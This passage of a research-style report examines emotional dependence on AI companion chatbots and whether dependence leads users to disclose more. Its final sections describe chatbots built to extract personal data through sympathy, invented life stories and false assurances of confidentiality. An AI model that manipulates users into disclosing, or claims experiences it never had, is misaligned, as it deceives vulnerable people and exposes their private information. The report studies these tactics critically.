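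Both datasets are from late 2024, which is old for this technology. Newer and more representative surveys found that 4% of American adults use chatbots for companionship (Pew) and 6% for an emotional or romantic connection (Verasight), but neither figure covers distress or trouble cutting back. Dependent users are presumably a fraction of these groups, so the share of American adults who are emotionally dependent on a chatbot is probably well below 6%. The rate among people with AI partners must be higher, but nobody has a sound estimate.

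Most users seem to feel rather little for their chatbot, even on companion apps. *Neuroticism predicts stronger emotional bonds with AI chatbots* (Petrova, 2025) describes a survey by Yingjia Huang and Jianfeng Lan of 103 people who used Chinese apps such as Doubao and Xingye. Average scores for emotional closeness were low. Trust and "addiction" contributed most to the closeness users did feel, and Huang and Lan took the addiction scores to reflect daily habit more than illness. Some users treated the character like a digital pet and checked on it regularly without much feeling. Others wanted a level-headed adviser. Several complained that the chatbot was stiff and repetitive, and one compared it to a customer service script.

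The sample was small, and newer models may be somewhat less stiff, but the Character.AI survey had similar results. On a seven-point scale, participants on average agreed that they would be sorry if the chatbots disappeared (5.0), but their average answer on whether they felt out of touch without them was slightly below the midpoint (3.6). Most would miss the chatbots but could live without them. Studies of devoted users, such as the Replika users who felt closer to their chatbot than to their friends, describe a minority.

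### Three kinds of vulnerability

Vulnerability means a raised risk of harm or exploitation. It can come from the person, their circumstances or their relationship with the platform. It is different from dependence, though each can increase the other.

Some people are more vulnerable to emotional dependence because of traits they already have. Those with anxious attachment worry that the people they love will leave, and they seek constant reassurance, which an AI partner can keep giving. Dagnino and colleagues found that studies linked emotional dependence on AI with anxious attachment, loneliness and a tendency to see the chatbot as human. In the 28-day randomised trial that OpenAI ran with MIT, people who tended to become strongly attached in relationships were also more likely to fare badly. Huang and Lan found closer bonds among people high in neuroticism, meaning they are prone to anxiety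 and unstable moods. One user told them, "He's always there, no matter what mood I'm in."

Being young and being male are risk factors for compulsive AI use in the studies that Dagnino and colleagues reviewed. So many of the participants were students that the age finding may reveal little about people over 30. All four studies that examined depression found that it was associated with compulsive use, though the strength of the link varied a lot. Depression may lead people to use chatbots, or heavy chatbot use may make people depressed, and most of these studies can't show which.

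Circumstances such as bereavement can make even a robust person vulnerable. Bereaved people may have lost the person they would have turned to for comfort. One participant in the Character.AI survey said that the chatbot felt like a new friend to be close to after losing someone like that in real life. Bereavement is also common among potential users: 18% of the older people in the Guangzhou survey had lost someone in the previous year. Chen and colleagues adjusted their results for bereavement but did not test whether bereaved people become more dependent.

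Of the study's 427 respondents, 168 had used AI for company in the previous three months. After adjustment for health, income, education and other differences, these users scored about 1.2 points lower than non-users on a loneliness scale from 3 to 9. The gap was about 1.6 points among people with relatively few friends and relatives to call on, and 0.7 points among those with more. Among users, however, loneliness was about 0.75 points higher for each extra point on the five-point dependence scale.

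Using an AI for company was associated with less loneliness, but depending on it was associated with more. Both could easily be true, since people who use an AI without depending on it may be less lonely than non-users and much less lonely than those who depend on it. But Chen and colleagues surveyed everyone only once, and recruited them through health centres and community activities instead of drawing a random sample. Perhaps sociable, confident older people are quicker to try a chatbot, and the loneliest of those who try it come to depend on it.

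An unhappy marriage can leave someone isolated even if they live with other people. One Character.AI user reported no longer talking to her husband, and another described being addicted to characters who helped in hard times, "even though i'm married and have a family". Zhang and colleagues expected single people to seek more companionship from chatbots than people with partners, but single people sought slightly less and used the chatbots less intensely. Having a partner is therefore a poor sign that someone isn't looking for company, though the finding doesn't show that the partnered users were unhappy at home.

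Anyone who cares about an AI partner is vulnerable to the company that runs it. The company can change the partner's personality with a new model, forbid sex scenes, raise the price or close down. It also holds everything the user has told the partner. A human spouse can leave too, but their personality doesn't normally change overnight.

A user doesn't have to be weak to be exposed in this way. The contented wife from the hard cases is fully exposed. The exposure grows with attachment, because an attached user has more to lose, and becomes more serious with dependence, because a dependent user can't leave when the terms are bad. One Character.AI user recalled avoiding responsibilities to chat and obsessively refreshing the page during outages until the site came back. Someone in that state would probably accept almost any terms.

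Dennis is vulnerable because his wife died, his son rarely phones, and he confides only in an AI partner that a company controls. He has no history of anxiety or depression. His grief may ease within a year or two, but the company will have this control for as long as he uses the app.

### Support, intensity and disclosure on Character.AI

Zhang and colleagues provide the most detailed evidence on how these things are related. They recruited through Prolific, a website where people take part in research for money. Participants had to be native English speakers in the United States who had used Character.AI for over a month and talked to at least three characters. Of the 1,131 who finished the survey, three-quarters were 35 or under, 60% had a human partner, and half had used the platform for more than a year. The researchers paid 237 of them an extra $20 each to share their chat histories,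 which contained 4,664 sessions and 464,687 messages.

The researchers measured companionship in three ways, with very different results. When participants had to choose one main reason for using chatbots, 12% chose companionship. When they described the relationship in their own words, 51% used terms such as "friend" or "partner", and 12% used romantic ones. Among those who donated chats, 93% had at least one conversation that a language model classed as companionship. Evidently, many people sometimes use chatbots for companionship without considering it their main purpose.

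Participants also answered six questions on well-being, including life satisfaction, loneliness and a sense of belonging. They said how many friends and relatives they could talk to about private matters. A seven-item intensity score combined daily hours of use with feelings such as pride in using chatbots. The disclosure score measured how comfortable people felt telling a chatbot personal things, for instance whether they felt less embarrassed than usual, but not what they had told it.

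People with fewer confidants were more likely to use chatbots mainly for companionship and more willing to disclose, though both links were weak. People with more confidants had clearly higher well-being, and the researchers found no sign that a chatbot's companionship made up for having few confidants. This differs from the Guangzhou result, perhaps because Chen and colleagues compared users with non-users, while everyone in this study used Character.AI.

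Users who chose companionship as their main reason for use scored about half a point lower than other users on the seven-point well-being scale, after controlling for intensity, age, gender, relationship status and length of use. The gap was smaller with the other two measures of companionship.

Among people who used chatbots mainly for other reasons, well-being was 0.30 points higher for each additional unit of intensity. For companionship users, the estimated increase was 0.31 points smaller, which leaves almost no relationship between intensity and well-being. It would therefore be wrong to conclude that the most intense companionship users were the unhappiest.

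Well-being was lowest among companionship users who were most willing to disclose. For these users, each one-unit increase in willingness to disclose was associated with well-being about 0.30 points lower. Among other users, it was associated with very slightly higher well-being (0.08 points), a difference of 0.38 between the groups.

Both patterns rest on the roughly 133 people who chose companionship as their main reason. Neither was statistically significant when the researchers instead used people's own descriptions of the relationship. When they used the chat histories, the result for intensity was not significant either, and the statistical model for disclosure produced no result. The lower well-being of companionship users is therefore a fairly solid finding, while the finding about disclosure is plausible but unconfirmed.

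People who are willing to confide in a chatbot may tell it about serious problems. Of the conversations with a high level of disclosure, 61% involved emotional distress, 18% suicidal thoughts and 18% substance use. One person recalled foster parents who had called them "bad" and asked whether the chatbot could be a "pretend parent". The researchers found emotional or social support in 80% of all sessions, but some of the other chats are fiction. In one of their examples of support, a user asks a wise being how to carry on a legacy in an ongoing conflict, which sounds more like a fantasy story than a personal request for help.

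People were more likely to donate their chats, for $20, if they were more willing to disclose to chatbots, were single, had used chatbots for longer or had lower well-being. (According to the supplement's text, donors also used chatbots more intensely, but its table shows the reverse.) The donated chats are therefore probably more intimate than average, although donors could remove sensitive passages first and knew who would receive the rest. The researchers statistically corrected for differences in age, gender, relationship status and length of use, but not for willingness to disclose.

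A single survey can't show whether confiding in a chatbot makes people unhappy or whether they confide in one because they are already unhappy. In Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026), Diyi Yang, who led the research group, says that in many cases people feel lonelier engaging with AI, but the data show only that companionship users were worse off at the time. A study that followed people in four English-speaking countries for 12 months gives her claim some support. According to Hedrih's *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (2026), loneliness seemed to lead people to seek companionship from chatbots, which may have deepened their loneliness over time. If so, unhappiness is partly a cause of confiding in chatbots and partly a result of it.

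### Whether "vulnerable" is an insult

An adult who has tried an AI partner and deliberately decided to keep it may resent being called "vulnerable". The word suggests that they can't look after themselves, and it gives outsiders an excuse to overrule a private choice those outsiders find embarrassing. Many Character.AI users reported no harm, and some said the chatbots had made them better at talking to people.

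The objection is a good argument against labelling people by type. Loneliness, anxiety and youth are poor predictors of dependence. In the Character.AI data, number of confidants, age, gender, relationship status and length of use together explained only about 3% of the variation in who used chatbots mainly for companionship. A platform that treated every lonely customer as dependent would be wrong about most of them. It would also have to work out who was lonely, probably by analysing their chats, and would then hold one more sensitive fact about each customer.

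Vulnerability means being at risk, and competent people can be at risk too. A surgeon whose husband has just died is as intelligent as she was last month, but she is more likely to sign a bad contract. Vulnerability to the platform depends even less on the user's competence. It comes from the terms of the arrangement, just as a tenant is vulnerable when the lease lets the landlord change the locks.

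Calling someone vulnerable is insulting when it treats vulnerability as a permanent trait that cancels their choices. Saying what a person is vulnerable to, and for how long, is fairer and more useful. Dennis does his job at the depot as well as he ever did, and he chose Nell for sensible reasons, but for now he is in a weak position to refuse anything the company asks of him.

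## Does dependence make people disclose more?

During the winter, Dennis told Nell about the night in the hospital. By spring he had told her much more and couldn't sleep without talking to her. His dependence and his disclosures grew together, so the timing doesn't show whether dependence made him more open, confiding in her made him dependent, or grief led to both.

The claim is that emotional dependence causes people to tell an AI partner more than they otherwise would, which goes further than saying that dependent users disclose a lot. If this is true, Dennis would tell Nell less if he depended on her less, even if his grief were the same and his son still seldom rang. Platforms would also tend to collect the most intimate records from the users least able to leave.

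### Four explanations

According to the relief explanation, dependence could make people disclose more because it makes staying silent so unpleasant. Dennis relies on Nell to calm him down, and she can only comfort him about things he has typed. If something new is keeping him awake and he doesn't tell her, he gets no relief and has a bad night.

Trust, rather than dependence, could be what makes people disclose more. After months of kind replies and no visible harm, a user may come to believe it is safe to confide in an AI partner. Trust and dependence often develop over the same months, so they are easy to confuse. But if trust is the cause, a user who trusts the AI partner and could happily do without it will disclose as much as a dependent one.

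Disclosure could also cause dependence (the confession explanation). If Dennis has told only Nell about the hospital, he can't get comfort about it from anyone else without confessing again.

Or loneliness could cause both dependence and disclosure. Someone with nobody to talk to will probably tell an AI partner more and depend on it more, even if neither affects the other.

| Explanation | What researchers should find if it is right |
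|---|---|
| Relief | Dependent users disclose even when they think exposure is likely, and dependence comes before the extra disclosure |
| Trust | Users who disclose more think exposure is less likely, and a believable warning makes them hold back |
| Confession | Disclosure comes before dependence, and getting people to talk about personal matters makes them more dependent |
| Loneliness | Lonely people disclose more and depend more, and the link disappears among equally lonely people |

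More than one of these can be true of the same person. A lonely man might confess something, come to trust the chatbot because nothing bad happened, and later find that he can't sleep without it.

### The privacy calculus

Relief and trust are hard to tell apart from outside, because in both cases the user ends up typing the secret. The privacy calculus, a model that weighs what disclosure brings against the harm expected from exposure, helps to separate them. In a simple version, a user discloses when

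b + r > p × h

Here b is the ordinary benefit of telling, such as advice or closeness, and r is relief from distress. p is the probability of exposure as the user sees it, and h is the harm exposure would do.

Suppose a nurse is deciding whether to tell her AI partner that she once turned up for a shift drunk. She could lose her job if this got out. The numbers below are invented, and only their relative sizes matter.

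| The nurse's situation | b + r | p × h | What she does |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 2 + 1 = 3 | 0.1 × 50 = 5 | Stays silent |
| Dependence has raised r to 4 | 2 + 4 = 6 | 0.1 × 50 = 5 | Speaks |
| Trust has halved p instead | 2 + 1 = 3 | 0.05 × 50 = 2.5 | Speaks |

Suppose a user thinks there is a one in ten chance that intimate details she shares with her AI partner will be exposed. If she becomes dependent on it, she discloses them even though she still believes the risk is that high, whereas a user who has come to trust it does so because she now puts the chance at one in twenty.

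Suppose somebody truthfully warns her that the chance is one in ten. If she was merely trusting, she is back to weighing a benefit of 3 against an expected loss of 5, and she keeps quiet. If she is dependent, she already believed that figure, so the warning makes no difference. To stop her, it would have to exaggerate the chance and convince her that it was above 12% (6 divided by 50).

The relief r is the difference between how a user feels after disclosing something and how she feels after staying silent. Dependence can increase r by making silence feel worse, even if disclosing feels no better. A dependent user may therefore disclose more without getting more comfort from it than she did at the beginning.

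The harm h can also change. Once the nurse has confessed to one drunken shift, the details of a second may add little to what she stands to lose. If the extra harm is 20 instead of 50, the benefit of 3 exceeds the expected harm of 2 and she speaks, though she is neither dependent nor more trusting. We should therefore expect some growth in disclosure from anybody who keeps using the service, so growth alone is weak evidence of dependence.

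Dependence might even make people quieter on some topics. If a platform can close an account over forbidden content, a dependent user has more to lose from being caught. If this raises h to 70, the dependent nurse faces 6 against 7 and says nothing. This would apply mainly to topics that moderators police, such as certain kinds of sexual role-play. One of Ma and colleagues' interviewees feared that someone would report her for expressing political dissatisfaction.

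Ma and colleagues argue that as romances with AI partners deepen, disclosure becomes less of a calculation and more of a habit that keeps the relationship going. They are probably right about how it feels. But modelling disclosure as a calculation is still useful if it predicts what would change a person's behaviour, and it predicts that a warning will work on some users and fail on others who look exactly the same.

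### Seventeen people with AI partners

Ma and colleagues recruited their 17 interviewees between April and July 2025, mainly through Reddit, Discord and the Chinese social network RedNote. The ten women and seven men were aged 18 to 54, and most lived in China or the United States. The interviewers asked each person to describe the relationship from first curiosity through closeness to a breakup, real or imagined, and to say what they had felt comfortable sharing during it.

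All 17 participants said that their privacy boundaries (the limits on what they would tell a given party) loosened as they grew closer to the AI partner. Thirteen shared a wide range of information, including about sex, traumatic memories, money, illness and gossip about other people. One man found it "difficult to think of something I wouldn't share with her". The other four remained more reserved.

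Yet 11 of the 17 were afraid that other people, especially friends, family or colleagues, might see their conversations. Since 13 of the 17 had disclosed widely, at least seven of them must also have had this fear.

This overlap suggests that trust isn't the whole explanation, because people who felt completely safe would not have been afraid. But people can fear exposure without thinking it likely. In terms of the calculus, one student had a high h and a low p. He said he would feel "really ashamed" if his sexual conversations became public, but he thought his data was "not valuable" enough for anyone to single out.

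A former federal employee saw her situation differently. She believed that talking to her AI partner meant giving up her privacy, and she said, "I'm gonna choose her over privacy every single day." She clearly hadn't been reassured about the risk. Her choice fits the relief explanation well, but it doesn't prove she was dependent. She also said she had been a better person since they met, and people sometimes knowingly give up a lot for things they could live without.

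Many interviewees trusted their AI partners, often more than they trusted people. One woman, who hated it when people shared screenshots of her chats, said she felt safe with an AI. A man said his AI partner would never use his secrets for its own purposes. That may be true of the character, but the risk comes mostly from the platform. Seven interviewees worried about how platforms monitored and used their data. A user who considers only the character will underestimate the risk.

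One Nomi.ai user trusted the company too. He had talked to its chief executive on Discord, and the company had assured him that it used encryption. The platform can read his messages despite the encryption, so his trust may have rested partly on a misunderstanding. A clear explanation might have changed what he was willing to share, but it would probably have had little effect on the woman who had already given up on privacy.

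Loneliness also mattered. Nine of the 17 felt lonely or lacked emotional support, and closeness to the AI partner was especially important to them. But the other eight also loosened their boundaries, so loneliness can't be the only cause unless they were hiding it.

### When role-play stops protecting people

Many interviewees protected themselves with role-play, which let them have emotional conversations in character without revealing their real lives. The student who thought his data was worthless mixed real details about his name, height and looks with invented ones. But several people admitted that parts of their real selves slipped in as their trust grew.

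One man with several AI partners talked to one of them about his real life as he became more attracted to her. With the others he usually played a character, which he compared to having separate lives in different houses. This is only one man's account, but his general loneliness was the same whichever partner he was talking to, so something about the particular relationship must have made him more open. That could have been trust or attraction rather than dependence.

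Closeness can also make people more careful. In *Chatting with Confidants or Corporations* (2026), another interview study, users found it easy to open up to AI companions, but many began to question what they were sharing as the relationship deepened. They kept adjusting their idea of what was "safe enough" to tell. Even heavily dependent users may keep some boundaries. One Reddit user who self-described as "very addicted" said they would leave over an ID check.

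Ma and colleagues' finding that all 17 interviewees became more open with intimacy has another problem. The interviewers suggested signs for telling the exploratory stage from the intimate one, including trust and the sensitivity of the information shared. People who identified intimacy partly by how much they were disclosing would naturally report disclosing more once they were intimate.

The interviewees were also volunteers, recalling changes over months. Some people declined to take part after asking their AI partners whether they should. Nobody measured how dependent the interviewees were. The study is good evidence that people can disclose a great deal while fearing exposure, but it can't show how often dependence is the reason.

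### What happens when researchers choose the topic

If the confession explanation is right, people who are told to discuss personal matters should become more dependent. The 28-day randomised trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab tests this. In the trial, 981 people agreed to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*).

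The researchers randomly gave each person one of three versions of ChatGPT. One used text, one had a neutral, professional voice, and one had a more expressive and emotionally engaging voice. They also randomly assigned each person one of three instructions about what to discuss, which made nine groups. Some people could talk about anything. Some received a personal prompt each day, such as "Help me reflect on what I am most grateful for in my life." Others received a non-personal prompt each day, such as one about how historical events had shaped modern technology.

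The study measured four outcomes: loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot, and problematic use, meaning compulsive use with harmful consequences. The dependence questionnaire covered distress at separation from the chatbot and a feeling of needing it, which is close to the meaning of emotional dependence in this report.

People given personal prompts finished the month slightly less dependent than people who chose their own topics. The difference was statistically significant after adjustment for earlier dependence and time spent chatting (coefficient −0.06). They also had slightly lower problematic use but were slightly lonelier. Personal prompts appeared to reduce dependence most among people who had been more dependent early in the study.

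The apparent benefit of personal prompts faded among people who chatted for longer each day. Dependence also rose more steeply with daily chat time among people given non-personal prompts than among those who chose their own topics. Fang and colleagues suggest that the group given non-personal prompts may have come to rely on the chatbot for advice and decisions, but they did not establish why.

These results don't fit well with the idea that talking about oneself is strongly habit-forming. But the trial didn't test anything like a romantic relationship. Average use was only 5.3 minutes a day, and about seven in ten participants had never used a companion chatbot. Average dependence after the first week was 1.45 on a scale that starts at 1, so most people had hardly any. Reflecting on gratitude at a researcher's request is also quite different from choosing to confess a secret. Because everyone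 used a chatbot, the trial can't show whether ChatGPT made people more or less dependent.

The comparison between text and voice seems to give more support for a link between dependence and disclosure. People who typed disclosed more about themselves, according to an automated classifier, and finished more dependent than people who used either voice, at the same level of daily use. However, the text version also gave more empathetic replies, and typing is easier to do in private, so the format could have increased disclosure and dependence separately. Participants who trusted the chatbot more were also more dependent at the end, but the researchers measured trust only then and didn't assign it, so either could have come first.

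A larger set of trials found almost the opposite about personal topics. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, randomly assigned 2,028 British adults either to talk with a chatbot about emotional and personal topics or to debate British policy with it, for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

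People who discussed emotional topics scored 8.6 points higher on reliance, on a 100-point scale, and 6.7 points higher on comfort with sharing personal information. The gap in comfort grew from about 4 points in the first week to 9 in the fourth. The trial's measure of reliance included acting on the chatbot's advice and wanting to discuss problems with it between sessions. People who spent the month debating policy had less personal advice to act on, so part of the gap in reliance may not reflect emotional need.

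Kirk and colleagues report another result that avoids this problem. They looked for people who became sadder about conversations ending while liking the chatbot less, which they regard as an early sign of dependency. Emotional topics produced about one extra case for every 23 people, which modestly supports the confession explanation.

The two trials used different comparison groups, so their results don't directly contradict each other. In the OpenAI and MIT trial, people given personal prompts finished less dependent than people who could discuss anything they liked. In the British trial, people given emotional topics finished more attached than people who had to debate policy. Perhaps emotional conversation encourages dependence more than debating policy does, but less than choosing the topic freely. No participants in either trial were told to reveal a secret, so the effect of confession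 itself remains unclear.

### What happens when researchers make the chatbot warmer

The British trial also provides a rough test of the reverse, whether dependence leads to disclosure. Kirk and colleagues adjusted the internal workings of Llama-3.1-70B, an open language model, to produce five versions, ranging from one that was cold and formal to one that joked, claimed feelings and tried to build a relationship. Each participant got one version at random.

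Compared with the colder versions, the relationship-seeking ones raised separation distress, measured as sadness when conversations ended, by 6.0 points, but comfort with disclosure by only 2.5. If all the extra comfort came from the extra distress, each point of distress would add about 0.4 points of comfort. The true figure is probably lower, since a friendly chatbot would make people more comfortable whether or not they were sad to leave it.

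People were quite comfortable sharing personal information, averaging 68 out of 100 across all the versions, compared with 42 to 50 on the other measures of attachment. As in the survey of ChatGPT voice users, people didn't seem to need much of a bond to be this open.

But comfort may be the wrong thing to measure. According to the relief explanation, dependent people disclose because staying silent feels worse, so they may disclose even when they feel very uncomfortable about it. The woman who chose her AI partner over her privacy might have reported low comfort and still told the chatbot everything. To test the explanation properly, researchers would need to look at what people typed.

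One finding does fit the relief explanation unusually well. Over the four weeks, sadness at the end of conversations rose by about 1.9 points a week, mainly because of a jump in the last week, when people were about to lose the chatbot. Meanwhile, their sense that it understood them fell by 1.7 points a week. In the calculus, part of the benefit b was shrinking while the distress of going without the chatbot, which contributes to r, was growing. A person in that position could keep disclosing even as the reward shrank.

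### Which comes first over a year

Following the same people over time can show which change tends to come first. For *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 American users of Character.AI and managed to survey 439 of them again about a year later. The same team had earlier run the one-off survey that linked companionship use with lower well-being.

Users with a higher intensity score at the start were more willing to disclose a year later, even after adjustment for their initial willingness. Each additional standard deviation (a measure of how widely people vary) in intensity was associated with 0.28 standard deviations more willingness later. Early willingness to disclose had almost no relationship with later intensity (−0.03), and its relationship with later companionship use was small and not statistically significant (0.08). It also didn't predict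 whether people were still using chatbots.

This is the best evidence so far on the order of events, and it favours dependence leading to disclosure over the reverse. The evidence would be stronger if the intensity score measured dependence, but only two of its seven questions come close, the ones about feeling out of touch without the chatbots and being sorry if they disappeared.

One of the seven questions used to measure intensity is how many chatbots the person feels comfortable talking to about private matters. That question is largely about disclosure, so intensity may appear to predict disclosure partly because both measures include it.

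The study has other weaknesses. Nearly 63% of the original participants didn't return, mostly because they had left the recruitment website, and the most intense users were less likely to come back. Zhang and colleagues corrected for this statistically, but they couldn't know how the missing people would have answered. Another 108 people had stopped using chatbots and received a zero for both intensity and disclosure, which could have made the two appear related. The results were similar among the 331 people who still used chatbots, so the zeros probably weren't the main reason for the link.

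The analysis also didn't adjust for loneliness when it tested whether dependence or disclosure came first. It adjusted for age, gender, relationship status and length of use, but many people in relationships are lonely. Loneliness might have led some users both to use Character.AI intensely from the start and to become more open over the year.

*How AI Companionship Develops* (Hwang, Li and colleagues, 2025), a shorter study, casts more doubt on the confession explanation. The researchers surveyed 303 people who used Replika or Character.AI. People who disclosed more also tended to be more attached and show more signs of dependence, such as restlessness when they couldn't use the companion. But when the researchers analyzed disclosure and engagement together, engagement was the consistent predictor. They defined engagement partly as a mutual exchange of information, however, so holding engagement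 constant also removes some of the disclosure whose effect they wanted to isolate.

The same researchers then invited some of these people to talk once a week for four weeks to a plain chatbot, with no name or personality beyond being an AI companion. In the first week, participants rated their disclosures to it as less deep than those to their own companion, by almost one point on a seven-point scale. By the fourth week, the gap had narrowed to about half a point. But the gap in withdrawal, the discomfort they expected to feel without the chatbot, barely changed, from about 0.65 points in the first week to 0.64 in the last.

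People seemed to tell the plain chatbot more intimate things without finding it any harder to give up. Four paid conversations may be too few for dependence to develop, and 26 of the 110 participants dropped out, which could have affected the averages. Still, if deep disclosure quickly led to dependence, the two gaps should have narrowed together.

Overlapping questionnaires are a wider problem in this research. *Empathetic responses by AI legal assistants and user over-disclosure*, an experiment on whether a sympathetic chatbot gets people to reveal unnecessary details, measured emotional attachment partly by how willing people were to disclose. Any study that does this will tend to find that attached people disclose more, because willingness to disclose is part of its measure of attachment.

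### Lonely people, and people who aren't attached at all

Loneliness and dependence on chatbots often go together. *A critical narrative synthesis of psychological correlates, measurement, and reported findings*, another review, found this pattern in surveys that questioned people only once, so they can't show whether the loneliness or the dependence came first.

Loneliness may also change how people react to the same comfort. *When loneliness amplifies the risk of problematic emotional dependence*, a survey of AI companion users, found that people whose psychological needs the AI satisfied tended to be more dependent on it, and that this link was stronger among those who worried a lot about rejection. If so, loneliness and dependence may work together rather than being rival explanations for disclosure. A lonely person might come to need the AI after a few kind replies, and that need might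 then lead them to disclose more.

Heavy use can also leave a person lonelier. One woman interviewed by Zhang and Li spent more time with her AI after a conflict with her friends, and then stopped going out with them. In the year-long Character.AI study, people who were more willing to disclose to chatbots at the end also spent less time with others in person. If dependence makes people lonelier, an analysis that controls for loneliness could also remove part of dependence's effect on disclosure.

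People who feel no bond with a chatbot can also be very open with it. Cao, Laabadli and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes, Behaviors*, interviewed 21 Americans who used chatbots for many purposes. Most thought a chatbot couldn't share their feelings or care about them. They still told it highly sensitive things, because it understood their situation in detail and gave useful help.

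In the calculus, these people have a high b. A man who describes his symptoms in full to get a better answer discloses a lot without needing any comfort. Measuring the effect of dependence therefore means comparing what a person disclosed with what they would have told a useful and patient chatbot anyway. Somebody like Dennis, who told Nell his worst memory before he became dependent, might have told such a chatbot most of what he disclosed.

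### Which explanations survive

The explanation that confiding in a chatbot creates dependence has the weakest support, at least in its strong form, where each secret makes the user more attached. Personal prompts slightly reduced dependence in one large trial, early disclosure didn't predict heavier use a year later, and people opened up to a plain chatbot without becoming more reluctant to lose it. The British trial is consistent with a weaker version, where weeks of emotional conversation make some people more dependent.

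Loneliness surely contributes, but it can't easily explain why one man told his real life to one AI partner and played a character with the others. It also didn't predict how intense people's relationships were in the survey by Ebner and Szczuka. It seems better at explaining who starts confiding in a chatbot than how much they disclose.

Trust and relief both remain plausible explanations, and they probably apply to different people, or to the same person at different times. Trust explains well why users disclose when they think their AI partner is harmless and forget about the company, but it can't explain why others expect to lose their privacy and carry on anyway. Relief explains that second group better. It also fits the order of events on Character.AI and the British trial, where distress grew as the pleasure faded.

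Dependence probably makes some people disclose more, but nobody has shown this directly. The average effect may well be modest, because people already tell chatbots so much without being dependent on them. It could be much larger for users who know the risks and would otherwise have kept quiet.

In a fairly simple experiment, researchers could measure the dependence of a large group of users, give half of them a truthful warning about who can read their chats, and compare what everyone discloses over the following month. If dependent users disclose more only because they trust the platform, the warning should make them cut back at least as much as other users. If they disclose for relief, many will believe the warning but keep disclosing intimate data.

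## How chatbots draw out disclosure

Dennis told Nell about the hospital partly because he wanted to tell someone and partly because of how she replied. She asked how he had been sleeping, matched his mood and brought up his wife again on later evenings. Another program might have replied with one polite sentence and not pursued the subject.

Behaviour like Nell's can have several causes. A company can design it, either as a feature of the app or through instructions that the model receives before each conversation. A model can also learn it in training, because developers usually reward the replies that people prefer, and people tend to prefer warm and attentive ones. It can also be a side effect of the character the model is playing. A jealous boyfriend character on a role-play platform may beg the user to stay because jealous boyfriends do that in stories, whether or not the company wanted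 longer conversations. Outsiders usually find it hard to tell which of these causes is responsible.

### Chatbots built to collect personal details

The best evidence on chatbots deliberately designed to draw out personal information comes from *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information* (Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues, 2025), a randomised trial with 502 people. It tested 12 chatbots, built by combining three open language models with four sets of written instructions. One set simply told the model to chat, another told it to ask for personal details at every turn, and a third told it to help with the user's request first and then ask. The fourth, called "reciprocal", told it to ask while offering sympathy, acceptance, short stories about other people's experiences and assurances of confidentiality.

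Participants thought they were only giving their opinion of a chatbot. The researchers explained the real purpose afterwards and let people withdraw their data. They checked some answers against the recruitment website's records and confirmed that 40 people had given false details.

| Instructions | Personal details obtained | Perceived privacy risk | Confirmed cases of false details |
|---|---|---|---|
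| Just chat | Almost none | Low | 3 |
| Reciprocal | More | Low | 4 |
| Ask directly | Most | Higher | 16 |
| Help, then ask | About as many as asking directly | Higher | 17 |

The blunter chatbots collected the most personal information, but much of it was untrue. "I felt like I was being interrogated," one participant said. People trusted the reciprocal chatbot about as much as the one that just chatted, even though the reciprocal one asked for personal details about as often as the blunt ones did. A company that wanted accurate profiles of its users would probably choose the reciprocal chatbot.

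People were also much more likely to disclose personal details in conversation than on a form. When a form offered a more personalised chat in return for personal details, 24% of people gave any, compared with more than 90% of those who used chatbots instructed to ask for them.

Participants in the trial had a single conversation with an unfamiliar chatbot, and the details they gave most often were age, hobbies and country, which are far less intimate than a sexual fantasy or a death in the family. The reciprocal instructions also combined several techniques, so it is unclear which of them worked. The trial doesn't show that any companion platform gives its models such instructions. A company could write fairly similar ones, without the requests for data, just to make a companion pleasant to talk to.

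Instructions didn't fully control the chatbots either. One of the smaller models typically asked for personal details in the first two or three rounds, then gradually shifted to just answering questions. In 54% of conversations with the direct chatbots, the model helped with the user's request before asking for anything, although nobody had told it to, presumably because it had learned to be helpful in training.

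### Follow-up questions and invented secrets

A follow-up question prompts the user to say more about one thing they have said. If Dennis writes that he slept badly and Nell asks what kept him awake, an honest answer is more intimate than his first message.

A chatbot's questions have to fit the conversation, though. In the trial by Zhan and colleagues, one participant was discussing siblings and childhood memories when the chatbot suddenly asked for contact details, which felt "odd". People who used the reciprocal chatbot praised its questions for staying on the subject. The largest model obtained the most personal information, perhaps partly because it often asked several questions at once. People noticed that it asked for a lot, but they didn't rate it as a greater privacy risk.

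Chatbots probably learn much of this questioning in training, since a good question makes a reply seem attentive. Developers can also instruct them to do it. In ordinary use, it is easy to confuse trained habits with developers' instructions. A woman interviewed by Ma and colleagues went to ChatGPT for information about a legal case and found that it began "sharing more emotional things". The model may have been following her tone, but she felt it was opening up to her.

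When one person confides in another, the other often confides something in return. A chatbot can prompt the same exchange, but the personal details it shares have to be invented. One man told Ma and colleagues that he and his AI partner began by talking mostly about "herself and her mind", and that he then shared his first name, his age and perhaps his country. *No license required* (Hengesbach and Winters, 2026), a consumer groups' report on therapist characters, quotes a chatbot's line "I've lived pieces of this too". The company or the character's creator may have written a life story for the chatbot. If not, the model can make one up from the many human life stories in its training data.

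Chatbots draw out disclosure less reliably by sharing invented secrets than by asking good questions. *Uncanny Valley in Conversation?* cites one chatbot whose disclosures about itself encouraged people to share deeper thoughts over time. It also cites another whose deep disclosures did not create intimacy and unsettled some users. In robot experiments it cites, disclosure did not increase liking as it usually does between people.

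The paper's own experiment suggests one reason for the mixed results. In it, 193 university students had a short, scripted session with an AI counsellor that looked like either a machine or a person. The counsellor said nothing about its own experiences, shared a little about them, or disclosed deep emotions. Students felt closest to the machine-like counsellor when it disclosed a little. With the human-like one, ratings generally rose as the disclosures got deeper. Students didn't find the deep disclosures more inappropriate, but these disclosures made the machine-like counsellor seem less human.

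AI partners usually have a human name and often a human face, so deep invented secrets may suit them better than they suited the machine-like counsellor. But the experiment measured closeness and trust after one session, not what the students disclosed. Some people dislike the technique whatever the chatbot looks like. A few participants in the trial by Zhan and colleagues called the reciprocal chatbot's relatable stories "inauthentic" or "unnecessary".

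### Mirroring the user's mood

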